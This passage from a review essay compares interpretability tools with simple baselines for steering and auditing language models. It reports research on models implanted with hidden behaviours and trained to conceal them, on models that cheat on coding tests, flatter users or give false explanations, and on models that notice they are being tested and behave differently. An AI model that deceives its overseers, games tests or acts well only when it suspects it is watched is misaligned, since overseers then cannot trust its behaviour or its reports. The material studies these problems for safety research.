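If the best detector among the latents is not the best one for steering, researchers need another way to choose. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that track the model's input from latents that change its output. They first find the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. Then they amplify the latent after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes:

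$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. This output score needs no labelled data and takes only one extra run of the model per latent.

One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair in a later layer had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

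Arad and colleagues then dropped latents with low output scores and ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from comparing their filtered latents with the published AxBench score. Compared with their own unfiltered latents, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31, so some other difference in set-up must account for the rest of the reported improvement.

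Filtering also changes which concepts are tested. Each AxBench concept belongs to one latent, so dropping a latent drops its concept. The filtered SAE score covers only the remaining concepts, while the prompting score covers all 500. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a dropped concept.

The same caution applies to the results of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who trained 90 SAEs on three models for *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, while selecting by output score gave 0.23–0.29. They tried several groups of latents and kept the best group for each SAE, which may inflate the result, and they did not include a prompting baseline.

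Wang and colleagues also tested whether latents with more accurate labels are more useful, as much SAE research assumes. The rank correlation between an SAE's label accuracy and its steering score was 0.30, which means that the SAE with more accurate labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Among latents selected for steering, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

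Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that how crowded the dictionary is around a latent's direction partly predicts how much steering strength that latent needs. Measuring this crowding doesn't require running the model, but the relationship is modest and weakens in deep layers. An SAE may also split one concept among several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the few latents with the highest statistical scores works poorly, and suggests adding related latents whose directions resemble a probe's.

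### The reply to AxBench

In "Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines", Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) went further and replaced the SAE's labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs in each run.

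With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to the LoRA score for several forums, but prompting still did better. The claim in the paper's title holds only against weaker baselines, such as the published scores for difference in means.

Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their own labels. When they reran prompting, its score rose too, probably because "baseball" is an easier request than many of the original labels. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

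The results also depend on how the latents were selected. AxBench sampled latents at random, while the reply keeps 50 pairs that match especially well from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an SAE contains any latents that steer well, and the SAE evidently does, but it does not show how likely the SAE is to have a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original labels, the results largely agreed with AxBench.

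The method also uses labels, which removes one of the SAE's main advantages. Anyone with thousands of tagged posts can compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1 on them. The reply takes its scores for those methods from AxBench, so it does not show whether going through an SAE is better than using the tags directly.

Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate strength for each latent as another improvement over AxBench, which they say used one strength for every latent. But Wu and colleagues write in AxBench that they selected the best strength for each method "independently for every concept". Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, with 20 instructions instead of 10 and repeated cross-validation, but individual tuning cannot explain why their scores are so much higher.

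In the reply, SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the judge's separate score for including the concept, so most of its remaining deficit must come from answers that ignore the instruction or read badly. With a "China" latent amplified, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its total was 0. Asked how to say "good evening" in French with an "alcohol" latent amplified, the model replied "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

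Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and therefore think it is less useful in production. They also report being unable to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the available SAEs. But some of the zero scores may be judging errors. For example, when the "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave no credit for the concept.

### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

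Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair comparison, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. For someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball, prompting is the obvious baseline, because developers have already done the training that makes it work.

A prompt is a less relevant baseline for someone who wants to know whether an SAE has found the model's own representation of baseball. The better comparison is with other ways of finding a direction, such as difference in means. Successful steering can also support a latent's label. If amplifying a latent makes the model write about baseball, the latent's link to baseball is unlikely to be an accident of the dataset used to label it.

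AxBench's task also suits prompting unusually well, because it is easy to ask a model in words to mention a named concept. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) tested a subtler task, controlling which of seven kinds of question the model asked about a topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. Morise built each steering vector from up to 100 latents, and on Gemma 2 9B these vectors beat a prompt for five of the seven kinds.

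The largest gap was for questions about the scope of a claim, where steering succeeded 92.5% of the time and the prompt 25.5%. At layer 31, steering averaged 95% over all seven kinds and the prompt 82%. Without the scope questions, the prompt's average rises to 91%, so much of the gap comes from one instruction that better wording might fix. The steering results are also the best over many strengths, with no separate data used to choose the strength. Although Morise had at least 10,000 labelled examples of each kind, the main comparison does not include a plain difference in means. The experiment therefore shows that steering can work better than prompting, but not that an SAE was needed to produce the vectors.

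Steering is more clearly useful when the model might detect a prompt's purpose or a user might override the prompt. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks as one reason to want alternatives to prompting. A steering vector adds no text for a user to contradict, and an operator can adjust its strength while the model runs. In AxBench, however, models followed instructions less well with every method as its strength increased.

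### Suppressing a concept

Researchers also use steering to suppress a concept, and two early results on using SAEs for this conflict. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the results on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, as about as poor as those on probing. Researchers continued to try SAEs for unlearning in 2025. Wu and colleagues cite a more favourable result, a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code. The SAE offered the best available trade-off between control and preserving the model's other abilities. SAEs can therefore outperform other methods even when researchers know the concept in advance.

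A more important case arose in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

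Prompting works poorly here because a suspicious model may not believe a prompt that says the situation is real. More realistic tests would help, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that they are hard to build, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Anthropic instead tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by intervening on the model's internals.

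The researchers steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. For example, they took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." The other ten were SAE latents with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content".

Steering with each of the 14 chosen latents made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions, which was 0 without steering, was between 0 and 5% for most of the latents and reached 8–9% for some. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself to cause them. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

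The effect varied between tests. The rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. Anthropic could not rule out that some vectors also suppressed ethical behaviour directly, though it thought this unlikely given the prompts and labels.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this as a case where a simple method, a vector from a single pair of prompts, worked best and SAEs failed to beat it. The evidence in the system card suggests a result closer to a tie. In a separate set of longer, multi-turn audits, the system card highlights two vectors for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour: one from the fictional and real prompts, and the "Fake or suspicious content" latent.

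Anthropic also did not design the experiment to test whether SAE latents or prompt vectors steer better. The researchers adjusted steering strengths informally, scaled the latents but not the prompt vectors to a common size, and found some of the latents by looking for ones that resembled the prompt vectors. Even so, a tie means the SAE provided no advantage over the prompt vector, which required only two short sentences.

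## Finding what nobody has specified

Nanda's team still sees a use for SAEs because, unlike probes, they do not require researchers to name a concept in advance. In the exchange with Marks about sparse probing, Nanda wrote that most good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. But one of Nanda's co-authors compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which make partial sense of data without revealing its true structure. The co-author thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other techniques, particularly black-box ones.

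Testing whether an SAE can find what nobody has specified requires different baselines. A probe cannot serve as one, because it has to be trained on a concept someone has already specified. But an investigator can read what the model under study wrote, search its training data or ask it questions. Another language model can do all of this quickly, so an SAE has to outperform a language model with that access.

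In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) method with a simple baseline for finding how two models behave differently. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. For the SAE method, they ran the answers through another model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers. For the baseline, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped and summarised them.

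On new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate, but the SAE method's were narrower. For example, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The baseline described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the baseline detected that a model finetuned on risky financial advice wrote answers of about 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method detected that another finetuned model assumed its users were women, because this assumption rarely affected its answers to these prompts.

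### The 2025 auditing game

Kempf and colleagues could check the differences they found but could not count the ones they missed. In an auditing game, the researchers plant the answer themselves, so they can tell when a method misses it.

For its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Auditors had to find the single motive behind its odd habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

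Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools helped auditors win the auditing game by leading them to the incriminating training data. But semantic search, which matches passages by meaning instead of exact wording, can find that data without looking inside the model. Marks, who worked on the game, later listed semantic search among the baselines that had turned out surprisingly good.

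Marks draws two lessons from a strong baseline. The first is that the task was easier than people thought, so an SAE's success on it is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful. The second is that researchers need interpretability less often than they thought. Which lesson matters more depends on the baseline. Marks considers semantic search almost entirely an example of the second, because it lets people understand training data without any interpretability. The first matters more when a linear probe exposes the same flaw in a dataset as an SAE, since a probe used that way is arguably an interpretability tool too.

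In another case, from Marks's own work, the task was to classify people's professions from short biographies, using training data in which gender and profession went together. Marks and collaborators removed the latents that a person judged to be about gender, so the classifier could no longer rely on them. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. Marks still defends the idea behind the method, because it removes a known bias without labelled examples that separate gender from profession, which few other techniques can attempt.

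### Turning activations into text

Two newer tools produce sentences instead of lists of latents. One, the activation oracle, is a copy of a language model finetuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them. An investigator can insert activations from the model under study and ask, "What is the secret word?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, which included answering questions about a model's instructions and predicting the text before or after an activation.

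The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, but were tested on finetuned ones. Twenty of the finetuned models hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method.

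These comparisons leave out black-box methods. The best of these had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on the secret-word and user-gender tasks but did worse on the hidden-instruction task. Oracles also tend to guess confidently when they are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues observed that simple prompting already works well for the more ordinary problem of detecting a model's false statements.

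A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model, $V$, to describe an activation $x$ in a text $t$, and another, $R$, to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - R(t)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad t \sim V(x)$$

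An NLA works like an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. Its reconstructions capture 60–80% of the variance. The formula doesn't reward true statements, and NLAs often invent details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their statements are right about 64% of the time on general topics but only 24% of the time on specific quotes or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens.

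Anthropic then replayed the 2025 game with an AI auditor. It reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts. Under the same restriction, auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools, so the NLA did help. Anthropic withheld the training data because in practice the harmful data might be very rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

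The advantage disappeared when auditors could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. Search alone did well, and the NLA added nothing. When auditors could also search the data from later training stages, they did worse, because they expected to find the cause there and looked in the wrong place. NLAs did help in this condition, but partly by making up for a poor search strategy. SAEs didn't help in any condition. The NLA's success also depended on the layer. One trained two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but never mentioned reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

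### Games with many models

A tool might work on one hidden behaviour by luck, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from admitting to it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

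The researchers compared 13 tool configurations. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. The best one made the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and the investigator won 58.0% of the time with it. This tool needed a second language model to generate many varied openings. When the investigator had to write its own openings, text completion did no better than chat.

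White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. SAEs had one clear success, with a document-trained model biased against AI regulation. Chat alone found the bias in 1 of 16 runs and SAEs found it in 8, but activation oracles found it in 14 and two of the black-box tools in 15.

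Good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the test cases. Its SAE latents pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. So a tool's score in this kind of game also depends on how well the investigator uses it.

The results also depend on how researchers implant a behaviour. The text-completion tool found over 80% of the behaviours in document-trained models, probably because it got them to reproduce their training documents. Its advantage largely disappeared on conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of model is more like a future AI with a hidden aim.

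Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando* (2026), controlled what a model reveals when asked. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third gave no explanation, and a third cited a false rule based on unrelated facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict others. Its accuracy was:

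| Method | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Asking the model why | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching refines the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the input would change the answer. It beats the ten-decision baseline by about four to six points. Zhong and colleagues also included a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. Compared with the best baseline in each column, relevance patching scores 2.6 points higher, 2.4 points lower and 0.2 points higher, with a margin of error of about two points on each score. The voting program has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule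 is a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the SAE failed. Its latents reflected which facts were in the input, but barely distinguished the facts the rule used from the rest. Gradients did distinguish them, because they measure effects on the answer. Explaining a model's decision requires information about causes, which a list of what the model represents may not contain.

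### Behaviour that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for the same weakness in behaviour that arises naturally. In their method, CHIVE, a model answers several thousand prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 10–15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

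In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11, because the first part of the code gives 0 to 9 and the code then adds 2. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else. The original parameter names evidently caused the mistake.

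The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a specific edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would mean running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

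Opus's predictions from the transcript alone had an AUROC of 0.814 on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and on how much Opus could use it, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The tools also did not help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. With the NLA, Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

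The tools did affect some of Opus's conclusions. In the `randomNum` case, the NLA described a random integer "between min and max", which helped Opus see that the names caused the problem. In another case, Gemma looked up the goals of the Twitch streamer xqc, although the user had named nobody. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA's output was about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

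The NLA's outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined its outputs for 479 true claims and found the cause stated explicitly for only three. Vaguer clues were common, but the outputs mostly repeated what Opus could already read, and adding the clues to the prediction from the transcript raised AUROC by only 0.001.

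This helps explain why the same tools do well in auditing games. A model trained to hide the word "moon" may have moon-related activations during a conversation that never mentions the moon, so an investigator only has to look for something out of place. Nothing was out of place in the `randomNum` conversation, and the difficulty was knowing that the parameter names, which were visible in the text, mattered. Success on implanted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain natural behaviour.

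### Could a language model have guessed?

Opus judged hypotheses that someone else had proposed, but defenders of these tools mainly recommend them for generating new ones. So Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models could generate hypotheses without an NLA. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause.

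In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked this explanation first in nine of ten attempts to guess the cause. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked it first in three and in its top three in six. Across all four cases, both models included the published cause in their top three guesses at least 60% of the time.

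The comparison covers only four cases, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. One case, about a model planning its rhymes ahead, had also appeared in earlier research that the guessing models may have seen. Still, getting guesses from a language model takes almost no effort, so anyone can make this comparison before crediting a tool with a discovery. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be better at suggesting hypotheses in other settings, such as scanning thousands of transcripts for something odd.

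### When nobody can check the answer

Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, calls it a fair test and became less confident in the tools because of it. But in a reply below the post announcing the results, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Marks argued that the study did not test the strongest case for interpretability. CHIVE includes only behaviour whose cause an investigator can find by editing the prompt. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where such behavioural methods fail. For instance, a model may behave well only because it has detected a possible test, without mentioning this in its output. It may also give an answer with flaws that it has detected but that are too subtle for people to notice.

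Marks had made a similar argument in 2025, attributing only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. Marks saw more value in cases where no dataset can separate two ways of thinking, such as a model giving the answer it believes and a model giving the answer it expects people to believe. Another participant in that discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

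The cases Marks has in mind have no known answer to score a tool against. Anthropic reports that NLAs showed signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changed when it should. It tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away.

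These checks show that the measurement rises and falls with test awareness, but not that 16% is correct. In a test where the model could commit blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

The checks also don't show whether the awareness caused the good behaviour. Researchers have to intervene to find out, as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The post about CHIVE recommends treating causal claims as only suggestive when they are based on reading activations alone. It also notes that most interpretability case studies in Anthropic's system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the tools added.

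Even for unspoken awareness, a simple baseline is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work, but they prefer NLAs because a follow-up question may prompt the model to work out something it had not considered earlier, and because a deceptive model could lie.
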